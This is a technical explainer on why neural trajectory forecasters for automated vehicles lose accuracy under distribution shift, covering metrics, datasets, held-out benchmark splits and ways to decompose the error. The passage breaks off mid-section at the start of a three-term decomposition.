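# Why trajectory forecasters lose accuracy in unfamiliar situations, and how to make them robust

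## What does a trajectory forecaster do, and when does its accuracy fall?

A trajectory forecaster predicts where road users will be over the next few seconds. An automated vehicle needs these predictions because manoeuvres take time, and a gap in the oncoming lane is only useful if it is still open when the vehicle gets there. *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) describes the software of such vehicles as a stack of modules. The perception module turns sensor signals into a list of objects and their positions. The forecaster then predicts each object's future path, and the planner picks a path for the vehicle that keeps clear of the objects. A wrong forecast can make the planner brake for a car that isn't going to turn, or carry on in front of one that is.

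Most current forecasters are neural networks trained on recorded traffic. They do well on new recordings that resemble their training data and worse on those that don't. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for measuring this loss of accuracy, lists unseen road layouts, unexpected manoeuvres and erratic driving among the situations that training data cover poorly. Such a difference between training data and later data is called distribution shift.

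### From tracks to several possible futures

Trajectory forecasters work from scenarios, which are recorded stretches of traffic about ten seconds long. Researchers split each scenario at a chosen moment into a history that the forecaster observes and a future that it must predict. In the task that the robotaxi company Waymo sets on its *Motion Prediction* page, the history lasts one second, and the forecaster must predict the positions of up to eight road users over the next eight seconds.

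A trajectory forecaster takes in the track of the object it is forecasting, the tracks of its neighbours, and a map. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo data, in which a track records an object's position, size, heading and velocity ten times a second, with gaps where something blocked the sensors. The map uses lines and polygons to represent lanes, road edges, crosswalks, stop signs and speed bumps, and the data also includes the states of traffic lights. Ettinger and colleagues found that a simple network given only a vehicle's own track had an average error of 2.63 m over eight seconds, counting the best of its six predictions. Adding the map, the traffic lights and the neighbours reduced the error to 1.34 m.

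The network's encoder turns each track and each piece of map into a list of numbers and mixes these lists, so that the numbers for a waiting car also reflect the cyclist in front of it. The decoder turns the result into coordinates. Most recent models mix the lists using attention, which computes how much weight each element should give to every other. Networks built mainly from attention layers are called transformers.

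The decoder outputs several paths because the same history can precede different futures. A car that slows before a junction may turn, stop or go straight on. A network trained to output a single path with the smallest squared error does best by predicting the average of these paths, which may run across the kerb. The decoder therefore usually outputs six paths, called modes, and a probability for each. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) describes the common training method, winner-takes-all, which finds the mode closest to the true path in each training case and corrects only that mode's coordinates. A separate term in the training objective adjusts the probabilities.

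### Measuring the error

Let $y_1,\dots,y_T$ be the true positions of a road user at $T$ time steps, $\hat y^k_t$ the position in mode $k$ at step $t$, and $p_k$ the probability of that mode. Two measures take the distance to the best mode, averaged over all steps or read off at the last one:

$$\text{minADE}=\min_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert y_t-\hat y^k_t\rVert,\qquad \text{minFDE}=\min_k \lVert y_T-\hat y^k_T\rVert .$$

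Neither contains $p_k$. Brier-FDE adds a penalty for a low probability on $k^*$, the mode with the closest endpoint:

$$\text{Brier-FDE}=\text{minFDE}+(1-p_{k^*})^2 .$$

The miss rate is the share of $N$ cases in which no mode ends inside a window $W$ around the true endpoint:

$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y^{k}_{n,T}\notin W(y_{n,T})\ \text{for every } k\big].$$

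On the Argoverse 2 dataset the window is a circle of radius 2 m. Waymo uses a rectangle whose size depends on the road user's speed. The collision rate, finally, is the share of scenarios in which a predicted path comes within a distance $d$ of the true path of another road user. Read as a comparison at each time step, with $z^j_t$ the true position of neighbour $j$, that is

$$\text{collision rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\lVert \hat y^{k}_{n,t}-z^{j}_{n,t}\rVert<d\ \text{for some } k,t,j\big].$$

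Navarro and colleagues set $d$ to 0.25 m. Ettinger and colleagues define a related overlap rate using only the most probable path, and test whether the objects' outlines intersect, so the two figures are not comparable.

A small example shows how the measures work. A car approaches a junction at 10 m/s and goes straight on. Positions are measured in metres ahead and to the left of its current position. The forecaster assigns probability 0.2 to mode A, in which the car goes straight on but a little slower than it actually does, and 0.8 to mode B, in which it turns right.

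| Time | True position | Mode A | Error of A | Mode B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (10, 0) | (9.5, 0) | 0.5 m | (10, −1) | 1 m |
| 2 s | (20, 0) | (19, 0) | 1.0 m | (17, −4) | 5 m |
| 3 s | (30, 0) | (28.5, 0) | 1.5 m | (21, −12) | 15 m |

Mode A is the better one, so minADE is 1.0 m and minFDE is 1.5 m. The final error is within the 2 m circle, so the forecast does not count as a miss. Brier-FDE is 1.5 + 0.8² = 2.14. If a cyclist is waiting in the side road at (21, −12), mode B's path hits them and the scenario counts towards the collision rate.

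This forecast is good by minFDE, but a planner that acts on the most probable path would use an endpoint 15 m from the true one. Swapping the two probabilities would fix this without changing minADE, minFDE or the miss rate. Only Brier-FDE would change, to 1.54. Even its penalty is mild, adding at most the equivalent of one metre when a forecaster gives the right future no probability.

Real forecasters show the same gap. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) reports that, on Argoverse 2, the best of its model's six predicted paths ends 1.17 m from the true endpoint on average, while the top-ranked path ends 4.08 m away. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because the best of six can only be picked once the true path is known. *PanguMotion* (2026) treats the top-ranked path's score as the one that reflects practical decisions, and the score over six as a test of coverage. MoCAR's Brier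 penalty averages 0.66, while giving all six paths equal probability would produce a penalty of 0.69. The model therefore seems to have almost no ability to rank its paths, though the high penalty may partly reflect crowding. Knoche and colleagues point out that minFDE rewards putting several paths close together, and near-duplicates have to share their probability.

The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison. Knoche and colleagues took one trained model, DONUT-NLL, and selected its six output paths by two different rules. The paths selected for distance had a minFDE of 1.03 m and a soft mAP of 0.16, while those selected for coverage had 1.33 m and 0.50. Waymo ranked entries in its 2023 challenge by soft mAP, where higher is better. According to Waymo's *Motion Prediction* page, soft mAP credits the most confident path that matches the actual path, ignores further matches, and averages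 over types of manoeuvre so that rare ones count as much as driving straight. A claim that a forecaster "loses 20% of its accuracy" in new scenes therefore means little unless the measure is named.

### Datasets and models

Researchers in this field often use four datasets. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has 103,354 segments of 20 seconds each, 574 hours in total by Waymo's count, from six US cities. Argoverse 2 has 250,000 scenarios, also from six cities, each with five seconds of history and six seconds to predict. nuScenes is far smaller, with 5.5 hours from two cities and positions only twice a second. ETH-UCY contains pedestrians in public spaces and almost no vehicle traffic. Researchers usually train on all but one of its locations and test on the remaining one, which makes it an early test of forecasting in unfamiliar places.

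The model names that come up most often belong to transformers from 2021 to 2023:

- AutoBot is a small one, with 1.5 million adjustable parameters in Navarro and colleagues' tests, designed to forecast several road users jointly.
- MTR, the Motion Transformer, won Waymo's 2022 challenge. It produces 64 candidate futures and discards near-duplicates until six remain.
- Wayformer keeps to simple attention layers throughout and had 15.1 million parameters in the same tests.
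- QCNet, built with Argoverse 2 in mind, encodes positions relative to each road user and lane, and outputs its six modes directly.

In the lecture slides *Trajectory Forecasting*, Navarro begins the history of learned forecasters with Social LSTM (2016), which replaced hand-written rules of interaction with learned ones but could predict only one future. Social GAN (2018) could predict several. Both models are now outdated, as are their predecessors.

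Waymo is holding no formal challenge in 2026, according to its *Challenges* page, but its leaderboards remain open. In Knoche and colleagues' July 2026 comparison, their DONUT-NLL leads the Waymo test set with a soft mAP of 0.50. The best ensemble (several models with pooled outputs), IMPACT, scores 0.48. ModeSeq scores 0.45 alone and 0.47 as an ensemble in *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026). In Xu and colleagues' October 2026 table of single models on Argoverse 2, the original DONUT has the best Brier-FDE at 1.79, followed by MoCAR at 1.83 and DeMo at 1.84. QCNet scores 1.91 and MTR 1.98. Both tables come from teams with a model of their own near the top, and the Waymo table omits methods that use lidar (laser range measurements) or extra training data. The tables are therefore good evidence of which models are in the leading group, but weaker evidence of their order within it.

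QCNet and DONUT differ by 0.12 on that measure. Robustness research has kept testing the older models. Navarro and colleagues, for example, ran their 2026 tests on AutoBot, Wayformer, MTR and one other model from the same period. One has to check case by case whether the newest designs lose accuracy in the same situations.

### Changed scenes and changed behaviour

Write $X$ for everything the forecaster receives about a scenario and $Y$ for the future that follows. Recorded traffic is a sample from a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

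$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X).$$

$P(X)$ describes which scenes occur, and $P(Y\mid X)$ describes how people move in a given scene. A forecaster learns to estimate $P(Y\mid X)$ for the kinds of scenes sampled from $P(X)$ as training examples.

In an input shift, $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. An example is a vehicle moving from a district of long straight roads to one full of junctions, where people drive at junctions the same way in both districts. On Argoverse 2, Xu and colleagues found that QCNet's minFDE was 1.10 m for paths that bend by less than 45 degrees and 2.37 m for sharper turns. The average over all cases was 1.25 m, which implies that about one case in eight was a sharp turn. If half the cases were sharp turns, the average would be about 1.7 m, even with the same network and the same driving habits.

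In a behaviour shift, $P(Y\mid X)$ itself changes. Suppose two towns have identical junctions, but drivers turning across oncoming traffic wait for a four-second gap in the first town and a two-second gap in the second. If the next oncoming vehicle is three seconds away, a waiting car stays put in the first town and pulls out in the second, even though the inputs are the same. A forecaster trained in the first town will assign a high probability to the car staying put in the second, when it actually pulls out.

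Whether a change is an input shift or a behaviour shift depends on what $X$ contains. For example, many drivers leave longer gaps in rain. A rainy week is an input shift if the data record the weather. Otherwise it is a behaviour shift, because scenes that look the same in the data are followed by different motion. Driving datasets made of tracks generally lack weather and time of day, as Navarro and colleagues note, so much of what looks like changed behaviour may be due to a missing input.

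Real drops in accuracy tend to have several causes. Xu and colleagues took forecasters trained on Argoverse 2 and ran them without retraining on its predecessor, Argoverse 1, where the forecast covers three seconds instead of six. DeMo's minFDE rose from 1.17 m to 2.03 m and QCNet's from 1.29 m to 1.55 m, even though shorter forecasts should be easier. MoCAR's rose only slightly, from 1.17 m to 1.24 m. Argoverse 1 has a different mix of movements, but it also supplies only two seconds of history, labels road users differently and lacks recorded velocities, which the researchers had to derive from smoothed positions. The effects of these differences can't be separated using the total errors alone.

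### Why recordings contain so little danger

Vehicles usually go straight at constant speed, Ettinger and colleagues write, so to build the Waymo dataset they had to search a collection orders of magnitude larger for merges, unprotected turns and close encounters. Collisions are even rarer. Navarro cites a rate of 1.9 rear-end accidents per million miles for human drivers. The Waymo dataset contains 574 hours of driving, or about 11,500 miles at an average of 20 miles an hour, and a human driver would have roughly a one in fifty chance of a rear-end accident over that distance. This estimate is crude because the dataset is not a random sample of driving, but collisions are too rare for a search for interesting scenes to make up the difference.

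Rare situations have little effect on either training or average test scores. In training, a handful of near-collisions hardly affects an objective summed over hundreds of thousands of ordinary cases. In testing, an extra error of 10 m in one scenario out of a thousand raises the average error by only 1 cm, so a forecaster can have an excellent average score while failing in the scenes where planning most depends on its forecasts.

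The remedy for a loss of accuracy depends on its cause. If training lacked roundabouts, recordings of roundabouts from any town will help, provided people drive through them in the same way. After a behaviour shift, more data from the old town only reinforce the old predictions, so the forecaster needs examples from the new town or an input that distinguishes the two towns. If velocities are missing, the data processing needs repair. Examples of near-collisions may have to come from simulation, which is safe but, as Navarro points out, potentially unrealistic. Some scenes are harder for any forecaster because people in them choose different options. Separating this difficulty from the forecaster's lack of preparation requires decomposing the error. Where the scene itself is harder, retraining will recover little accuracy, and the planner has to allow for more than one future.

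## How is the loss of accuracy measured?

Researchers can test a forecaster in unfamiliar traffic by withholding one kind of scenario from training and training on the rest of the dataset. They then compare the forecaster's error on the withheld kind with its error on scenarios of the familiar kind that were not used in training. The rise in error is the generalisation gap. Using a single dataset avoids the format differences that a new one would bring, like those between Argoverse 1 and Argoverse 2.

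### Holding out one kind of scenario

Navarro and colleagues describe such held-out splits with two functions. A characterisation function $c$ turns each scenario $s$ into a description, which may be one number or a long list of them. A splitting function $f$ then uses this description to put the scenario in one of two parts:

$$f(c(s))\in\{\text{seen},\ \text{unseen}\}.$$

Suppose $c$ counts pedestrians and $f$ withholds the 15% of scenarios with the most pedestrians. The forecaster then trains on quieter streets and is tested on the busiest ones. All the scenarios have the same format and come from the same kind of sensor, so differences between datasets don't affect the result. However, the test can't contain anything the dataset's vehicles didn't record. The split also produces mostly an input shift, because drivers from the same cities appear in both the training and test sets.

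ControlledShifts, their benchmark, applies this method to about 45,000 Waymo scenarios, with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Validation scenarios are of the familiar kind but aren't used for training. The team tested AutoBot, Wayformer, SceneTransformer (7.6 million parameters) and a version of MTR with 27.2 million parameters instead of 60 million. They also tested a naive baseline, a small network that receives only the track of the ego vehicle (the one that recorded the scene), with no map or neighbours. They trained every model once on each of three held-out splits and once on a random split as a control.

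The background-agent split uses labels from *CausalAgents*, by Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, which mark the road users that influence the ego vehicle. All other road users are background agents. Here $c$ counts the background agents in each scenario, and $f$ withholds the scenarios with the most. Navarro and colleagues then delete the background agents from the test scenarios. They reason that a forecaster that relies on the right road users should predict the same path without them.

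The safety split withholds the 15% of scenarios with the highest safety-relevance score. *ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the toolkit for computing such scores. The toolkit measures each road user's own motion, including speed, acceleration and deviation from the speed limit, and how close each pair of road users comes to a conflict. One measure of conflict is the braking needed to avoid a crash, $\Delta v^2/2d$ for a closing speed $\Delta v$ and a gap $d$. For example, a car closing at 10 m/s on another car 20 m ahead needs to brake at 2.5 m/s². The toolkit caps these quantities and computes their weighted sum, with extra weight for road users near the ego vehicle and for encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. It then divides the sum by the number of road users scored. The scheme comes from SafeShift, a 2024 benchmark that scored danger anywhere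 in the scene.

For the road-layout split, the team turned each map into a graph and summarised it by how heat would spread through it. Heat stays near its source at first and reaches distant parts later, so the summary captures both single junctions and the overall layout. The team grouped the maps into ten clusters and withheld the most clearly separated clusters for testing. These contained mainly long, straight roads with few crossings, so the forecasters trained on complicated roads and were tested on simple ones, the reverse of the usual concern.

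### Displacement error and collision rate disagree

The table gives the average change from validation to test over all five models.

| Split | minFDE | Miss rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6% | +1.3% | −0.2% |
| Background agents | +21.1% | +26.3% | −21.9% |
| Safety relevance | +10.9% | +2.0% | +25.6% |
| Road layout | +13.0% | +8.5% | −5.4% |

These averages include the naive baseline, which mostly makes the effect look smaller. For the four learned forecasters that take the map and the neighbours as input, minFDE rose by 23.3%, 12.9% and 17.4% on the three held-out splits, and the collision rate changed by −24.3%, +30.0% and −4.9%.

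Whether a loss is visible depends on the measure. The safety split shows the smallest loss of the three splits by minFDE, but it is the only one that shows a loss by collision rate. Judging by miss rate alone, forecasters seem to handle dangerous scenes about as well as any others, and MTR's miss rate on the safety split fell by 2.9%. In absolute terms, Wayformer's collision rate there rose from 5.2% to 6.6% of scenarios, which is about 95 more scenarios in a test set of roughly 6,750.

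Collisions probably fell on the background-agent split because deleting road users leaves fewer of them to hit. They may have fallen on straight corridors because few paths cross there, but that drop could also be noise, since AutoBot's collision rate fell by 7.3% even on the random split, where there was no shift.

A low collision rate doesn't prove that a forecast is good either. On the random test set, the naive baseline had a collision rate of 4.6%, against 6.1% for Wayformer, although its best endpoint was 10.7 m off on average and Wayformer's was 2.3 m off. Navarro and colleagues take this as a sign that the accuracy gains of larger models haven't improved safety. But the metric may also penalise reasonable forecasts, because the neighbours' recorded paths include their reactions to what the ego vehicle really did. If the ego vehicle had turned instead of going straight, the oncoming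 driver might have braked. If a collision on any of the six modes counts, a forecaster will also be penalised for covering more manoeuvres. The rise on the safety split is still informative, because it compares each model with itself, but ranking models by collision rate is risky.

Average displacement and safety can also rank planners differently. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared planned paths with those of expert drivers in 151 difficult Waymo scenes. Human annotators and an automated checking system judged whether each planned path added a threat that the expert's path did not. The planner with the lowest average displacement over five seconds (2.44 m) added threats in 65% of scenes, compared with 51% for the planner with the highest (2.62 m). Three planners separated by 18 cm can't establish a general rule, and within a single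 planner's output, larger displacements did go with more threats. But the direction of an error matters as well as its size, because a path that is off by half a metre towards a cyclist is worse than one that is off by the same distance away from the cyclist.

### The quality and stability scores

To compare models over all the splits, Navarro and colleagues condense their measures into two scores. Both begin with a ratio. For measure $m$, the ratio divides a reference model's error by the error of the forecaster under test, so values above 1 are good:

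$$\rho_{\text{split}}=\frac{m_{\text{split}}^{\text{reference}}}{m_{\text{split}}^{\text{forecaster}}},\qquad \text{score}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\sqrt{\rho_{\text{seen}}\;\rho_{\text{unseen}}}\,.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of five measures, "seen" refers to the validation scenarios, and "unseen" refers to the test scenarios. The reference is the naive baseline trained on the same split for the quality score, and the same type of forecaster trained and tested on the random split for the stability score. The overall score is the average over the three held-out splits.

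Wayformer's stability on the safety split can be worked out from the published errors:

| Measure | Validation: random / safety | Ratio | Test: random / safety | Ratio | Square root of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier-FDE | 2.792 / 2.592 | 1.077 | 2.806 / 2.847 | 0.986 | 1.030 |
| minFDE | 2.306 / 2.113 | 1.091 | 2.327 / 2.356 | 0.988 | 1.038 |
| minADE | 0.880 / 0.828 | 1.063 | 0.887 / 0.904 | 0.981 | 1.021 |
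| Miss rate | 0.385 / 0.374 | 1.029 | 0.404 / 0.378 | 1.069 | 1.049 |
| Collision rate | 0.060 / 0.052 | 1.154 | 0.061 / 0.066 | 0.924 | 1.033 |

The average is 1.03, which makes Wayformer slightly more stable than the baseline of 1, even though its minFDE rose by 11.5% and its collision rate by 27% between validation and test. The score is above 1 because Wayformer did better on the safety split's validation scenarios than on random ones, and the square root lets that gain offset the loss in the test. A forecaster that halved its errors on familiar scenes and doubled them on unfamiliar ones would score 1.

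Removing the riskiest 15% leaves easier scenes for training and validation, but that can explain only part of the gain. Both splits divide the same 45,000 scenarios, so scene difficulty can't explain a difference in average error over the whole collection. The Wayformer trained on the risk split had an error of 2.11 m on the familiar 85% and 2.36 m on the withheld 15%, which averages 2.15 m over the collection. The Wayformer trained on the random split had an error of about 2.31 m on random samples of the collection. The difference is larger for the naive baseline, which averages about 8.0 m over the collection when trained on the road-layout split and about 10.6 m when trained on the random split. This gives the baseline a stability of 1.19 on the road-layout split, the highest value in the results.

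Something other than the shift therefore affected these numbers, and the first explanation to consider is chance in training. Navarro and colleagues attribute all differences to the shift, but they trained each model only once per split, so they can't rule out chance. Schumann and colleagues measured how much chance matters by training each of four models nine times on Argoverse 2, with a new random start and a different ninth of the data for testing each time. AutoBot's scores varied widely and Wayformer's only a little. In some comparisons the variation was large enough to reverse the order of two models. Because Wayformer's scores varied so little, chance is a less likely explanation for its 7% difference in ControlledShifts, though it had about seven times as much training data in the Argoverse 2 runs. An unreported difference between the training set-ups is also possible.

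A related weakness of the quality score is that it can drop when the naive baseline improves, even if the model gets no worse. MTR's quality drops from 2.31 on the random split to 1.84 on the road-layout split, although its minFDE is almost the same on both, because the naive baseline does better on the road-layout split.

Averaged over the three held-out splits, Wayformer has the highest quality score at 2.80, followed by AutoBot at 2.28, MTR at 2.24 and SceneTransformer at 1.76. The naive baseline is the most stable at 1.03, followed by MTR at 0.99, SceneTransformer at 0.97, Wayformer at 0.95 and AutoBot at 0.84. Navarro and colleagues note that the two rankings are nearly the reverse of each other. They report quality alongside stability because a weak model has little accuracy to lose. Wayformer's lead in quality and AutoBot's last place in stability are large enough to take seriously,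 though AutoBot's results also varied the most from run to run. Retraining the models could easily change the order of the other ranks.

### Causes that the splits leave mixed together

The stability score compares a forecaster's error on dangerous scenes with the error of a counterpart trained and tested on randomly drawn scenes. If dangerous scenes are harder for any forecaster to predict, the score falls even when unfamiliarity has caused no loss of accuracy. Separating the two effects requires the counterpart's error on the same dangerous test scenes, which the score leaves out.

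The test scenarios in the background-agent split both come from unusually crowded places and have had their background agents removed. Navarro and colleagues describe the test as exposing models to dense crowds of irrelevant road users, but those road users are no longer in the input. The naive baseline doesn't use other road users as input, so removing them can't affect it, yet its minFDE still rose by 12.3%. At least some of the learned models' 23.3% rise therefore probably comes from the places rather than the removal. Testing the models on the crowded scenarios with everyone left in, and on the quiet ones with background agents removed, would show how much.

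The same baseline, which uses no map, makes the road-layout result more convincing. Its minFDE fell by 4.6% on the withheld corridors, so these scenes were, if anything, easier for it. All four models that use the map got worse, by between 7.6% for MTR and 36.6% for AutoBot. Unfamiliar maps are a more likely explanation for this than harder scenes.

The safety score can rank dangerous scenes low when they are crowded. Two test sets that each held an independently selected 15% of the scenarios would share about 8% of the scenarios that appear in either. The road-layout test set overlaps with the other two by 9%, but the background-agent and safety test sets share only 1%, or about 130 scenarios where chance would give about 1,000. Navarro and colleagues present this low overlap as evidence that the splits test different things, but it also means that the safety test set contains few crowded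 scenes. A likely reason is that the score is divided by the number of road users. If one near-miss is worth 10 points and the other road users score nothing, the scenario scores 2 with five road users and 0.2 with fifty.

The toolkit's features also include Kalman difficulty, the error that a simple linear motion filter makes on a road user's path. If this feature had any weight in the safety split, the split selected partly for scenes that are hard to predict, whether or not they were dangerous.

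Navarro and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. The scores depend on the choice of reference. A constant-velocity model would be easier to interpret than a small trained network, but so inaccurate that every learned forecaster would look good beside it. Their three splits leave out other kinds of change, such as a move to another region or a different mix of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. They have tried the method only on driving. According to the toolkit's paper, its features describe motion and pairwise encounters but not the surroundings or sensor faults such as noise and occlusion.

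### Other benchmarks and their designs

Other recent tests differ mainly in what they withhold from training and what they compare the result with. Schumann and colleagues tested models trained on Argoverse 2 on German roundabouts. As a stronger reference, they trained the same types of model on other scenes from the roundabout data and ran both versions on the same test scenes, so scene difficulty affects both. Wayformer's minFDE was 8.07 m without training on the roundabout data and 2.98 m with it. This design requires training data from the unfamiliar setting, which a developer may not have.

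*LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) withholds individual road users instead of whole scenarios and describes them by their observed history alone. It averages errors over classes of Kalman difficulty so that a surplus of hard cases counts for less. MTR's errors rose by 5.0% for new combinations of familiar circumstances and by 14.7% where at least one circumstance was new. A split based on history alone avoids favouring scenarios in which something surprising happens after the forecast begins. A safety score computed over the full recording can favour them because it partly reflects the future that the forecaster has to predict.

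*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) removes left turns, right turns and journeys above a maximum speed from the Argoverse 1 training set, then tests on them. This makes it easy to say what the forecaster hasn't seen, which is hard with a score built from a dozen weighted features. But no real developer would train on data without turns, and the experiment measures how well a detector recognises the unfamiliar cases, not how much accuracy the forecaster loses on them.

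Splits by place are older. *Shifts*, a dataset from 2021, has a standard split that keeps some locations and all rain and snow out of training. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) divides nuScenes between Boston and Singapore. Traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore, and the junctions have different shapes, so this split combines an input shift with a behaviour shift. It more closely resembles a company's launch in a new country, but it makes the cause of any loss of accuracy harder to identify.

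Some researchers use more than one dataset. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, train on Argoverse 2 and test on Waymo, and vice versa. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026) converts 24 datasets to one format to test whether a computed distance between datasets predicts how well a forecaster transfers between them.

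The safety toolkit could also supply a different kind of split, based on dangers that road users avoided. Navarro and colleagues replace one road user's recorded future with motion at constant velocity, as if that person had failed to react, and score the scenario again. They repeat this for the ego vehicle and each of the others, and keep the change that raises the score most, if it passes a threshold. That change was to the ego vehicle in 34.4% of 5,000 Waymo scenarios, compared with 28.3% in Argoverse 2 and 19.7% in nuPlan, a planning dataset. Withholding these scenarios from training would test forecasters on traffic that looked uneventful only because someone reacted in time. The team has not yet tested whether forecasters fail more often in them.

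## Are the scenes harder, or is the forecaster unprepared for them?

Suppose a forecaster's average error rises from 2 m to 3 m in a new city. Retraining on data from that city might recover the whole metre, or almost none of it if the traffic there is harder for any forecaster to predict. A direct check is to train a second forecaster of the same type on the new city's traffic and test both on the same scenes. If the second one also has an error of 3 m, the scenes are harder; if its error is 2 m, the first one was unprepared for them.

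### A reference model trained on the new scenes

Write $P$ for the old data and $Q$ for the new, $f_P$ and $f_Q$ for forecasters trained on each, and $e_Q(f)$ for the average error of $f$ on the new data. The rise in error then has two parts:

$$e_Q(f_P)-e_P(f_P)=\underbrace{e_Q(f_P)-e_Q(f_Q)}_{\text{lack of preparation}}+\underbrace{e_Q(f_Q)-e_P(f_P)}_{\text{harder scenes}} .$$

Schumann and colleagues' roundabout test had this design, which the stability score lacks.

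*UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) converted several datasets to one format and trained the same models on each. An MTR model trained on Argoverse 2 had an error (Brier-FDE) of 2.08 on Argoverse 2 and 4.68 on Waymo. An MTR model trained on Waymo scored 2.13 on Waymo. The gap between the two models on Waymo, 2.55 of the 2.60 rise, measures lack of preparation, including any mismatch between the datasets that the conversion left in place. However, the Waymo model had ten times as much training data. When *UniTraj* trained AutoBot on 30,000 samples from one dataset or the other, by the same comparison, 1.85 of a 2.17 rise came from lack of preparation and 0.32 from harder scenes.

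They also trained AutoBot on single cities within nuPlan, with 10,000 samples from each. The last two columns follow from their Brier-FDE scores.

| Trained in → tested in | Score at home | Score in new city | Local model's score | Lack of preparation | Harder scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh → Boston | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Pittsburgh → Singapore | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 | −0.3 |
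| Boston → Pittsburgh | 2.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Boston → Singapore | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| Singapore → Pittsburgh | 2.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Singapore → Boston | 2.1 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

Lack of preparation explains most of the accuracy loss in every row. From Pittsburgh to Boston, it causes a larger loss than the one observed, because Boston is slightly easier to predict and this offsets part of the loss. Training in Pittsburgh prepares AutoBot for Boston much better than training in Boston prepares it for Pittsburgh.

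The result can depend heavily on how good the reference model is. MTR trained on Waymo had an error of 2.13 on Waymo and 3.10 on nuScenes, a rise of 0.97. MTR trained only on nuScenes scored 2.86 there, so only 0.24 of the rise seems to come from lack of preparation. But that reference had just 32,000 training trajectories. MTR trained on all three datasets scored 2.27 on nuScenes, and using it as the reference raises the share attributed to lack of preparation to 0.83. The best achievable error can't be higher than any reference's error, so the comparison gives a minimum for how much better training could reduce the error. It therefore makes sense to try several references and use the one with the lowest error.

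A local model can even be worse than the model under test. *PhaseShift* (Ranjan, Kumik et al., 2026) studied five signalised intersections in Florida. At four of them, a model trained only on the other sites had a lower error over ten seconds than a model trained on the site itself. Each local model had 100,000 training samples, but these came from 19 to 84 minutes of traffic and 6 to 43 signal cycles. One model trained on all five sites beat every local model, with median reductions of 36.8% in minADE and 22.0% in minFDE, so it would make a better reference.

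### Comparing cases of equal difficulty

Where there isn't enough new data to train a reference, one can compare old and new cases of similar difficulty. Feng and colleagues use Kalman difficulty, which is the error of a linear Kalman filter at the end of the path. The filter estimates a road user's position and velocity from the track and extends the motion. It doesn't use the map or neighbouring road users, and it isn't trained on either dataset, so it measures difficulty the same way in both.

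Divide the cases into difficulty bands $b$. Let $p_b$ and $q_b$ be the shares of band $b$ in the old and new data, and $e^P_b$ and $e^Q_b$ the forecaster's average errors there. Then

$$e_Q-e_P=\underbrace{\sum_b (q_b-p_b)\,e^P_b}_{\text{more hard cases}}+\underbrace{\sum_b q_b\,(e^Q_b-e^P_b)}_{\text{higher error at equal difficulty}} .$$

The mix of cases differs between datasets. Feng and colleagues put about 46% of Argoverse 2 cases and 42% of nuScenes cases in the band below 10 m, but only 24% of Waymo cases.

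Combining both controls is more informative. On nuScenes, Feng and colleagues compared the MTR trained on nuScenes alone with the one trained on all three datasets:

| Kalman difficulty | Trained on nuScenes | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 m | 2.73 | 2.23 |
| 30 to 50 m | 4.52 | 2.97 |
| 50 to 100 m | 4.25 | 4.20 |

More data reduced the error by a third in the middle band but hardly at all in the hardest band. The hardest cases may be close to unpredictable, or the combined data may still contain too few of them. The hardest band probably also has few test cases, so its scores are less certain than those of the other bands.

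Kalman difficulty measures how far a road user departs from simple motion, which doesn't always match how hard the case is for a forecaster with a map. For example, a car on a curved slip road has a high value, even though the forecaster can predict its path from the lane. The value is near zero for a car that stays at a stop line, even if it might well have pulled out.

The difficulty measure also depends on what actually happened next. If drivers in a new town pull out into smaller gaps, more cars leave the stop line and the data contain more "difficult" cases. Matching by difficulty then counts part of this change in behaviour as an increase in scene difficulty.

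A simple baseline's error is a rougher measure of how hard the scenes are. On the safety split of ControlledShifts, minFDE rose by 3.0% for the naive baseline and 12.9% for the learned forecasters of Navarro and colleagues. This suggests that the scenes weren't much harder to extrapolate, although the baseline had also trained without those scenes.

In *DriveMotion* (2026), a benchmark for predicting drivers' body movements, both causes matter. A baseline that repeats the last pose had an error of 7.14 on recordings from a vehicle fleet and 13.59 on videos from the web. A transformer trained only on the fleet recordings scored 6.04 on those and 19.68 on the web videos, while one trained on both sources scored 12.18 on the web videos. About 55% of the first transformer's rise in error therefore came from lack of preparation, and the rest came from harder recordings.

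### Splitting the loss into three terms

A reference model shows how much of the loss better training could recover, but not whether the new city has different scenes or different behaviour. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) propose DISDE (distribution shift decomposition) to separate the two in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Machine-learning papers usually call a shift in inputs, such as scenes, "covariate shift" and a shift in behaviour "concept shift". The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) applies both terms to forecasters and notes that the two shifts can occur together.

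Let $\ell$ be the forecaster's error on one scenario. For each kind of scene $x$, define its average error under old and new behaviour:

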